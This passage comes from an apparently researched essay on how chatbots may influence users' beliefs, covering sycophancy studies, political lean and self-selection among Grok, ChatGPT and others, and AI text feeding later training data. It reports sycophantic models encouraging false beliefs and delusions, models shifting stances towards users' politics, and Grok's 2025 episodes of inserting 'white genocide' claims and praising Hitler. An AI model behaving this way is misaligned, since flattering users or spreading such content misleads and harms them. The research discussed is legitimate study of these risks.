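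The severe ratings are also less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The researchers checked Claude's ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation that Claude rated severe and a person rated moderate would pass, and if that happened often, the true rate of severe cases could be quite different.

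The study's most relevant result for OpenAI is that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Anthropic reports in its summary that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice or moral judgments. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

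This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding thumbs-up ratings makes models more sycophantic. It also suggests that OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction won't fully solve the problem, because a person who never discovers that a belief is false may stay satisfied with the chatbot that encouraged it. However, people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

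Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They say they can't attribute the trend to any model using their data. The new models may have contributed, but different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic says that its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next, which is some reason to doubt that increasing sycophancy caused the trend.

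### The analysis OpenAI could have run

Neither of OpenAI's posts reports whether the A/B test changed what users believed. The company could have combined its own random assignment with the kinds of measures that Cheng's and Sharma's groups used:

1. Assign users at random to HH, to GG and to a third version that is less agreeable than either.
2. After a week, ask people in all three groups about a recent conflict, including how sure they are that they were in the right. Add a few factual and moral questions.
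3. Keep these groups on their assigned versions even if the update goes out to everyone else.
4. Return everyone to the same version, and ask again a month later to see what has lasted.
5. Compare everyone by the version they started with, including people who have stopped using ChatGPT.

Without the third step, the control group would also have received HH once OpenAI released it to everyone, and a later survey would have shown little about its effect.

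Such a study would need only a small fraction of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Judging from the confidence interval in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people's ratings of whether they were in the right have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If HH moved people by 0.1 points relative to GG, a tenth of the effect in that experiment, OpenAI would need about 4,200 answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only one in fifty people replied, it would have to invite about 210,000 users per version. The company would also have to check whether equal shares of each group replied, since people who had just been flattered for a week might be more willing to help OpenAI.

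A survey might not be necessary. OpenAI could have had a model search the existing A/B test conversations for the signs of distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues looked for. If these signs appeared in GG's conversations at Claude's rate of 0.048%, and in HH's at twice that rate, about 50,000 conversations per version would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a 20% increase would require about 900,000 per version, and somewhat more if many of the conversations came from the same people. The search would still miss anyone who changed their mind without mentioning it, but random assignment would make it far more informative about the effect of a version than a count from a single week.

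OpenAI also had some experience with this kind of research, having worked with a team at MIT in autumn 2024 on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study found that ChatGPT's voice mode made no difference to people's wellbeing, and that the heaviest users were worst off. Self-selection could explain the result about heavy users, because lonely or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

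Running the full analysis on HH raises an ethical objection. Once OpenAI suspected that the update was encouraging people's delusions and impulsive decisions, it would have been hard to justify keeping some users on it for another few weeks to measure the harm. The objection is much weaker for a test that gives a random group a less sycophantic model than the current default. OpenAI has to test such models on users before release anyway, so it would only need to add questions about their beliefs.

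## Grok and its rivals: users who choose a chatbot that suits their politics

Unlike the users in OpenAI's A/B test, people choose which company's chatbot to use, and their politics may affect the choice. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the obvious example because Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. If Grok's users are more conservative than ChatGPT's, Grok may have made them so, or they may have picked it because they already were.

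### How different are the answers?

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate chatbots' answers to questions about 20 contested issues, such as abortion and deportation. They adapted the questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry or one-sided. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1.

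| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, instructed to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models gave default answers that appealed more to liberals than to conservatives. Grok's answers were about equally popular with both sides, but only because liberals liked them less than the other models' answers. Conservatives rated Grok's answers no higher than GPT's and slightly lower than Claude's. So if conservatives prefer Grok, its brand or owner may explain this better than its answers do, at least for Grok 4.1, the version studied. The results also varied by issue, with Grok's answers appealing more to liberals on abortion and more to conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes.

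A Swedish study also found that the differences between models depend on the issue. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write 148,302 texts, such as essays and blog posts, about 107 proposals from online voting guides for Sweden's September 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text. Grok stood out most on migration, crime and gender. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, including Grok, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

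On questions of fact, Grok may differ from its rivals even less. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* quotes a researcher who had not expected Grok to say so firmly that humans are changing the climate and that creationism is nonsense.

In ordinary use, a model may also pick up clues about the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested what six systems do with such clues in 7,500 scripted conversations. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking about a topic and pressing twice for a direct answer. The systems responded very differently on abortion:

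- GPT took a position and moved it towards whatever the user believed.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but didn't move towards their views.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservative users' views and gave liberals centrist answers. The older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals too.

All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion were capable of agreeing with users. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell whether such behaviour comes from training, from the system prompt or from a filter.

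In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) found that ChatGPT can also adapt to a user's politics across chats. They stored typical Republican or Democratic opinions in its memory or custom instructions, then asked questions on other subjects in new chats. ChatGPT's answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while its answers to the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study used three accounts and eight questions, so it shows that such adaptation happens but not how common it is.

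xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that presents itself as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February 2026. They used a program to estimate whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, but for only 53% of Democrats.

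Koch and Posztos have a better explanation for this than favouritism towards Republicans. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the apparent lean of the biographies followed the politician's own ideology on both sites, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. For example, in a sentence about Ohio's governor signing an abortion law, Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The biographies of the most liberal politicians therefore moved left.

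The example also shows that the program can't distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes someone who takes one. Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia doesn't isolate the effect of xAI's choices, since another company's model might write biographies the same way.

### Do Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots?

There is little evidence that users choose a chatbot that suits their politics. In Pew Research Center's survey from February 2026, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, counting independents who lean towards a party. Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* puts use among all adults at 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude.

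These figures limit how much sorting there can be. If half of all adults leaned Republican and every Grok user were one of them, only 16% of Republicans would use Grok. Most chatbot users also use more than one brand. The percentages of adults who use each of the seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has more than two.

In *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, a survey by the market-research company EMI Research Solutions, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they had used ChatGPT recently. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ChatGPT's liberal lean were driving Republicans away. But EMI's respondents seem to use AI much more than Pew's do, so they may not represent the public.

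The parties may differ more in how much they use AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. If frequent users hold more liberal views than other people, this difference could partly explain why.

The best evidence that users sort themselves between chatbots by politics comes from X, where they can tag Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine, and ask it to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both bots were available on X, so the overall politics of X's users can't explain the difference.

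However, people who publicly tag a bot under a political post may choose the one they think will help them win an argument. Fact-checks made up only 7.6% of interactions with the two bots, and people may choose differently when they want help with a private email.

Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes even stronger sorting among campaign professionals. Grok's users in that survey were nearly all Republicans, and Democrats favoured Claude. But campaign professionals probably care more than most people about how their choice of software reflects on them.

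He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had people choose between two fact-checking chatbots that differed only in their politics. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning outlets, and the menu listed examples of the outlets. Of the liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So people sort themselves by politics when the political difference is obvious and nothing else distinguishes the products. Real chatbots also differ in price, quality and whether they come preinstalled on a phone.

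### A 40-point gap without any influence

Suppose 70% of chatbot A's users support a carbon tax and 30% of chatbot B's users do. If these people already held these views when they picked their chatbots, the whole 40-point gap existed before either chatbot could influence them.

Asking the same people before and after a year of use, to see whether the gap has grown, is an obvious remedy but can also mislead. In the invented example below, both groups start using their chatbots at the end of 2024.

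| Support for the tax | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 66% | 70% | 74% |
| Users of B | 34% | 30% | 26% |
| Gap | 32 points | 40 points | 48 points |

The gap between the groups grew by 8 points from 2023 to 2024, before anyone used the chatbots, and by another 8 points from 2024 to 2025. If the groups would have kept drifting apart at the same pace without the chatbots, the chatbots had no effect on the gap. A researcher who had only the 2024 and 2025 data might attribute the second increase to the chatbots.

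As with Italy and France, earlier trends aren't enough to determine the chatbots' effect. The gap widened by 8 points in 2025. If an election campaign would have widened it by 11 points without the chatbots, they reduced the increase by 3, but if the drift would have slowed to 5 points, they added 3.

People may also choose a chatbot because their views are changing. Someone who has spent a year moving to the right may install Grok partway through, and would have kept moving right without it. In that case, the faster drift begins at about the same time as the chatbot use and would not show up in earlier surveys. Attitudes to AI are also shifting by party. Axios (2026) reports that 44% of Republicans say their opinion of AI has become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The mix of people using each chatbot may therefore be changing while researchers are trying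 to measure each chatbot's effect.

### When the answers depend on the user

Timoneda's results add another problem, which would exist even if everyone used the same chatbot. If a model adapts to its users, their earlier beliefs help determine what it tells them.

In a hypothetical example, one person rates their support for legal abortion at 70 out of 100 and another rates theirs at 30. Answers that agree with them move the first person up 3 points and the second down 3, while balanced answers move nobody.

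| The model's behaviour | Supporter | Opponent | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers for everyone | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Agrees with everyone | 73 | 27 | 50 | 46 |
| Agrees only with opponents | 70 | 27 | 48.5 | 43 |

A researcher with access to the chat logs might compare people who received supportive answers with people who received critical ones. If the model agrees with everyone, the two groups end up 46 points apart, but they were 40 points apart before they read the answers. Measuring exactly what each person read therefore doesn't solve the problem, because people's opinions influenced what they read.

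The average can also hide the effect. A model that agrees with everyone pushes the two people further apart but leaves their average opinion at 50, as a model that gives balanced answers would. To detect this, an experimenter would randomly assign people to a version that adapts to the user or one that doesn't, and report the effects separately for people with different prior beliefs. The value choice being tested would then be the rule for adapting, since the adapting model has no single stance.

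### Assigning chatbots, and asking about preferences first

Randomly assigning people to Grok or ChatGPT would remove the original differences between their users, but it would compare two whole products, not just their politics. Many participants would also go back to the chatbot they prefer, and the average effect would include people who would never use Grok unless paid to.

That last problem can make a large difference. Suppose 10% of people prefer Grok, and using it moves them 1 point to the right compared with ChatGPT, because they already agree with most of what it says. Suppose it would move everyone else 4 points. The experiment finds an average effect of

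0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7 points,

but in ordinary life the only people using Grok are those it moves by 1 point. The difference could also go the other way, if people who prefer Grok trust it more. A preference-recording design can separate the two groups:

1. Ask all participants which chatbot they would rather use.
2. Assign a random half of them to Grok or ChatGPT by lot, whatever they said, and let the other half choose.
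3. In the half assigned by lot, compare Grok with ChatGPT separately among people who prefer Grok and people who prefer ChatGPT.
4. Use the other half to check whether people really choose what they said they would, and whether a chatbot affects people differently when they have chosen it themselves.

The main drawback is the large sample required. If 8% of adults prefer Grok, researchers have to recruit 12,500 people to find 1,000 who do. Asking about preferences may also make people think about a chatbot's politics when they otherwise wouldn't have. He and colleagues tested assigned and chosen chatbots in separate studies, and only the participants who chose revealed a preference. The results therefore can't show how the left-leaning chatbot affects someone who would have picked the right-leaning one.

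An encouragement design leaves everyone free to choose but changes the incentives. For example, researchers could offer a random half of participants three free months of Grok's paid version. Suppose 30% of people with the offer use Grok, compared with 10% of the rest, and that the two groups' average opinions then differ by 0.6 points. If the offer affects opinions only by getting people to use Grok, and puts nobody off it, the effect on those it persuaded to use Grok is

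0.6 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 3 points.

This is closer to real life, but the result covers only people whose choice depends on a free subscription. It leaves out loyal Grok users and people who would refuse it even for free. The estimate is also imprecise, because only a fifth of participants change their behaviour. To match the precision of an experiment in which everyone uses the chatbot they get, researchers would need about 25 times as many people.

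### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

A sudden change to one chatbot can reveal how that change affects users, even if nobody switches chatbots. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025, and two of the changes have fairly exact dates.

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its policies and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

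Another update took effect late on 7 July, and the next day the account posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that the update had been active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not at fault. It blamed Grok's instructions, which included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the posts it was answering.

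xAI says both changes affected the bot on X, so people who used only the Grok app might serve as a comparison group. But both episodes were probably too short to change many people's opinions, and the replies were so bizarre that newspapers around the world covered them, so the coverage could have caused any change in users' opinions. The episodes also provide little evidence about the effects of a mild lean that nobody notices.

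Users may also leave after such a change. Suppose half of 100 users support a policy, and 20 of the supporters quit over the change. Support among the remaining 80 is 37.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. To detect this, researchers would have to keep surveying the people who quit.

The change Timoneda found between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 was less conspicuous, but the two releases differ in many other ways. A better test would build on the work of Tsirtsis and colleagues, who removed single guidelines from Grok's instructions. xAI could remove one guideline for a random half of its users, keep everything else the same, and ask both groups about their opinions a month later.

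### Trusting a chatbot from the other side

People might ignore a chatbot whose politics they dislike, in which case its lean would mostly affect users who already agree with it. The evidence on this is mixed.

In the first study by He and colleagues, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines and then checked four with the left-leaning chatbot and four with the right-leaning one. Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly confirmed it as true, and fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly rejected it as false. How far the chatbot's politics seemed from the participant's own made little difference, except that true headlines favouring the other side gained less trust if the chatbot also seemed to be on that side.

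People also followed wrong verdicts. Their trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 when a chatbot called them false, so they don't seem to have been good at judging when to believe it.

But both chatbots also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and both usually reached the correct verdict. The experiment shows that people accept factual corrections from a chatbot whose politics are far from their own, but they may be much less willing to accept its view of abortion.

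A chatbot's well-known name may matter more than its political lean. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed a chatbot's reputation while keeping its instructions the same. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as one about rent control, with a ChatGPT model instructed to correct it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician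 from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). Warned participants wrote and argued more, but ChatGPT still persuaded many of them. By contrast, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings didn't prevent biased autocomplete from shifting opinions. People in a debate with a chatbot can see that it disagrees with them, so perhaps a warning gives them more reason to resist.

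The warnings also made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let AI challenge their political and economic views again. A reputation for bias might therefore reduce a chatbot's influence on people who use it and drive others away. Developers only partly control this reputation, because politicians and competitors also shape it. Two chatbots that give identical answers could have different effects because people have heard different things about them.

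### People who would never choose it

Experiments that assign people to a chatbot, as most of the stance experiments described earlier did, include participants who would never have opened it on their own. If a liberal in such an experiment moves towards Grok's position, this is good evidence that Grok could influence liberals who read its answers, but it is not evidence that Grok is influencing liberals now, because few of them may be reading its answers.

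The results also can't be applied directly to Grok's loyal users. An average effect could come mostly from people who had never encountered Grok's arguments, while regular users have already heard them. If a study finds no average effect, resistance from people who dislike Grok could be hiding an effect on people who trust it.

Experiments that assign people to an AI product are most useful where people have little choice, because they can measure the product's effect on people who would never have chosen it. An employer may provide only Copilot, and Grok's public replies on X can reach people who never asked it anything. Grokipedia can also reach people who avoid Grok, because other AI systems cite it.

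## AI-influenced writing that becomes training data

A model's text can reach later models as well as people. Someone may paste a paragraph from ChatGPT into a blog post, or adopt a judgement from its answer and repeat that judgement in their own words. Developers may then include the post in the web pages they collect to train their next models. An AI-written encyclopedia such as Grokipedia could carry one company's phrasing into another company's model in the same way.

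When AI-influenced writing becomes training data, influence runs in both directions. If a model's views on euthanasia match the public's, either may have learned them from the other. This doesn't affect an experiment that assigns people to models with different stances, because the stances stay fixed while the experiment lasts. Over several generations of models, though, a model's stance depends partly on what users of earlier models wrote.

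### Three developers and the same cultural change

Suppose we score public opinion on some issue, with 0 for its position in text from before chatbots. Call that position the anchor. P is people's current position and M is the model's. In each period, people move a tenth of the way towards the model:

new P = P + 0.1 × (M − P).

The developer trains each new model on a mixture of old and recent text. If b is the weight on recent text and d is the shift that the developer's own choices add, then

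M = (1 − b) × anchor + b × P + d.

People stop moving when P equals M. Putting P in place of M in the second equation gives (1 − b) × P = (1 − b) × anchor + d, so in the long run

P − anchor = d / (1 − b).

If opinion ends up 2 points from the anchor, the cause could be a developer with a strong lean or one with a lean a tenth as large.

| Distance from the anchor | b = 0, d = 2 | b = 0.5, d = 1 | b = 0.9, d = 0.2 |
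|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| People after 10 periods | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| People after 100 periods | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.27 |
| People in the long run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model in the long run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Final model, retrained without recent text | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

In all three cases, opinion would have stayed at 0 if the developer had added no shift. But with b = 0.9, the loop multiplied a small shift by ten. In that case, the developer could have reduced the final change from 2 points to 0.4 by lowering b to 0.5, without changing the shift.

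The public and the model agree perfectly at the end in every column, so comparing them then doesn't distinguish the cases. The speed of the change doesn't either. If people moved only a hundredth of the way in each period, the developer with b = 0 and d = 2 would produce exactly the same path of opinion as the one with b = 0.9 and d = 0.2 does in the table. The public could even have moved by 2 points for reasons unrelated to AI, while a model with b = 1 and d = 0 followed.

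Researchers need data about the models as well as the public to distinguish these cases. They could measure d from a saved copy of the first model, because people hadn't yet moved when the developer trained it. They could also measure d by retraining the final model without recent text, and comparing the versions trained with and without that text would give b. An experiment could measure how far people move towards a model, which would help rule out the case where the model only followed the public.

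The example assumes that the developer adds the same shift to every model. If the developer stopped doing this, people would drift back to the anchor, by 10% of the remaining distance per period with b = 0 but only 1% with b = 0.9. The effects of a temporary quirk could therefore last a long time if later models learn mostly from recent text.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

The value of b depends partly on how much recent text shows a model's influence. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 33% for English-only pages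 and 17% for pages with no English. AI text was least common on sites that many other important sites link to, where it appeared on about 12% of pages, compared with 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites.

These figures cover everything online at the time, including old pages, so the share among new pages should be higher. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They also found signs that AI text makes the web's content less varied and more positive in tone, but no significant evidence that it makes style less varied. Visokay and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by the company Graphite that models primarily wrote nearly half of English-language articles, a share that had been roughly stable among new articles since early 2025. AI text's share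 of the whole web can keep rising after its share of new pages levels off, because older pages contain less of it.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead looks for whole sites of mostly machine-written prose. It estimates that they made up 20.9% of the English-language sites it could classify from January to July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Among sites that Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025, the share was 13.6%.

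All of these numbers depend on detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on one called Open Pangram, set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written test texts. On real web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, perhaps because it reacted to site templates. In tests on languages other than English, it caught only 36% of AI-written texts.

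Researchers can correct a detector's results for its known error rates with the formula that Holzwarth and colleagues used for marker words in abstracts. Suppose Open Pangram flags 30% of English pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones. If it catches 72.5% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (30 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or 37.5%. If it catches 89.9%, the true share is 29.9%. Both catch rates come from tests by Visokay and colleagues, who rejected the higher one because that test included texts too similar to the detector's training data.

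The detector's catch rate on web pages can't be measured directly because no labelled AI pages are available, and many of the test texts came from 2023 models. If newer models are harder to detect, the true share of AI pages is above 24%, so the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow. Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, but by their own estimate it flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones.

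He and Govindan also used Binoculars, but only on longer passages of prose, and they combined its scores for 15 pages from each site. In their tests, using 15 pages instead of one reduced the share of machine-written sites they missed from 15.2% to 1.5%, and they wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. One of those sites hosts the Bible. Binoculars looks for text that a language model can easily predict, and the Bible appears many times in models' training data. He and Govindan treat their estimates as lower bounds because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

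Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't measure b, because developers filter the web before training on it and give some sources more weight than others. The detector would also count a page as human if someone wrote it alone but repeated a judgement they got from ChatGPT. That page may carry more of the model's values than one that was polished with ChatGPT, which the detector would count as AI text even though it may still express the author's own views.

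### Model collapse and the human text that limits it

The best-known research on this loop concerns model quality. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse and lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect that became known as model collapse.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can miss it. Suppose a dialect phrase occurs on average once per million sentences, and each new model learns from a million sentences generated by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences contains the phrase is about 37%. A model trained without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, so all later models may lack it too.

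Other researchers replied that this happens mainly when each generation's output replaces the earlier training text. If developers keep the original human text and add to it, every new model is trained on the phrase again and the damage is limited. Developers have good reasons to do this, so extreme model collapse is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to commercial models.

Old human text also limits the shift in opinion in the worked example. With b = 1, there is no anchor, and people move by a tenth of d in every period without stopping. With any lower b, they stop at d / (1 − b). But this limit can still be far away, and adding new human text may not help much. An essay written by hand in 2026 may be excellent for keeping a model fluent, but the writer's opinions may have come from an earlier model.

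### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop could entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user receives their own evidence and consults the AI system, which learns from all of them. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count some of the same evidence again in each round, and everyone becomes overconfident.

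Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ how much weight each user gives to the AI system's. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to settle on a false value. Users keep receiving good evidence, but their borrowed confidence grows faster. At or below 1, they eventually find the truth. With 100 users, both weights only have to exceed 0.1.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a company with 500 million users can't give each of them the weight it would give one of a hundred. The condition depends on the total weight given to all users, multiplied by each user's trust in the system. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in any one person tends to shrink as the group grows, and that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against lock-in. The theorem is good evidence that double counting can lock in a group's beliefs,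 but it doesn't show whether real users are above the threshold.

They then simulated the loop with 100 artificial users, all played by a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano. In each round, the users consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert, but which was the same model summarising the users' own views. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for young people. On every topic, the users' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation that began with two opposing camps, opinions had concentrated near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

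GPT-4.1-Nano played everyone in this simulation, so no person's beliefs changed. The simulated users were told how far to trust the authority and never received new evidence about the topic. Because they all ran on the same model, they may also have converged on views it already tended to favour. Running the same simulation with an authority that never sees the users' beliefs would help separate that tendency from the effect of the feedback loop.

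The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts people mentioned and measured how closely related those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They expected the variety of concepts to start falling faster whenever the site switched to a newer version of GPT, which they assumed had learned from more recent human data.

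To test this, they used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to the weeks before a switch and another to the weeks after, then checked whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. If variety had been falling by 0.01 a month and suddenly began to fall by 0.03, the kink would be −0.02. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new users, should change smoothly and leave no kink.

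On the main measure, the slope turned significantly downward at all three switches the researchers could study. But for the switch involving a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the other measures gave mixed results. Over the whole year, the variety of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

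Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. A new version can differ in skill, style and what it refuses to discuss, any of which could change what people use it for. People's questions can also become less varied without their beliefs doing so. Someone who stops asking GPT-4 about religion may be as religious as before. As a check, researchers could look for kinks on dates when nothing changed, much as Yakura and colleagues did with false release dates for ChatGPT.

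The timing is another reason to doubt that the loop caused these drops. In the full loop, users absorb a model's ideas and write them down, and a developer then collects that writing and trains another model on it. Little of this could have happened between versions released only months apart.

### When variety survives

The artificial users in the simulation gave up their own views almost entirely. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) work out what happens if people keep some attachment to their own way of writing. They use "linguistic monoculture" to mean a population's loss of variety in word choice, sentence structure and other features of style.

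Each writer in the mathematical model has a fixed preferred style. In the long run, the writer's actual style is a mixture of the AI model's style, with weight λ, and the preferred style, with weight 1 − λ. If λ is the same for every writer, the gap between any two writers' styles shrinks to 1 − λ times the gap between their preferred styles. The table uses λ = 0.8.

| How the AI model learns | Share of the original gap that remains |
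|---|---|
| One fixed model for everyone | 20% |
| One model, retrained on everyone's writing | 20% |
| A personal model, with half of each update from the user's own writing | 33% |
| A personal model that learns only from its user | 100% |

The last two rows use the formula (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ), where ρ is the share of each update that comes from the user's own writing. With a shared model, variety disappears only if people conform fully or all prefer the same style to begin with.

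Retraining a shared model on everyone's writing changes the style people converge on, but it doesn't make them more alike than a fixed model does. The retrained model ends up at an average of the writers' preferred styles, weighted toward those who conform less. The developer's original style has no lasting effect unless the developer adds it again to later models, as the shift d does in the worked example.

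This result depends on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. If years of writing with AI change which styles people like, variety could still disappear. Personal models also look less attractive for beliefs than for style. A model that learns only from its user might preserve differences between people by agreeing with each of them. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

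Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might conform more than is good for the group. A writer gains from sounding clear and professional but ignores the benefit that others get from her distinctive style. In a version where every writer values fitting the norm at 3, keeping their own style at 1 and standing out from others at 1, each writer gives the AI model's style a weight of two thirds, although one half would be best for everyone. These values are invented, as are the parameters in the paper's own simulations, so the simulations can't predict how alike people's writing will become. To estimate how strongly people conform, researchers would have to follow the same writers for years.

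### Keeping a baseline

Before chatbots, researchers could count words in books, newspapers and social media posts to find out what people were talking about, an approach called culturomics. Kane, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, warn that this method is becoming less reliable, because words in recent texts may come from a model rather than a person. The maintainer of wordfreq, a database of how often people use words, has stopped updating it for this reason.

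Counts of topics may remain more reliable than measures of style. Kane and colleagues expect a study of interest in climate change to still find roughly the right trend if people only use models to polish their prose. That is plausible as long as the models don't also suggest what to write about.

They recommend sources with strong editors, such as newspapers and books from large publishers, and consider social media much riskier. Editors are only a partial safeguard. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets. Most biomedical papers now show signs of AI help, even though scientific journals also have editors.

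The safest text is old text. Kane and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which physicists prize because it is free of radioactive contamination. Dated archives are already useful in this way, since Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to measure their detectors' false alarms. The date should come from the archive, because a website can put any date on a page. But an archive that ends in 2021 can't reveal how people have changed since then, so researchers need other records as well:

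- **Provenance records.** A writing program could store which sentences the user typed and which a model supplied. Researchers could then remove pasted text without relying on a detector, although they would still miss ideas that the user had absorbed earlier. Developers could also record the date and source of their training text, which would help outsiders estimate b.
- **Unassisted speech.** Spontaneous conversation, as in the podcast studies of "delve", helps separate words that people have adopted from words they only paste. Recordings of the same people every year would be better still, because changes in who speaks could not explain the result.
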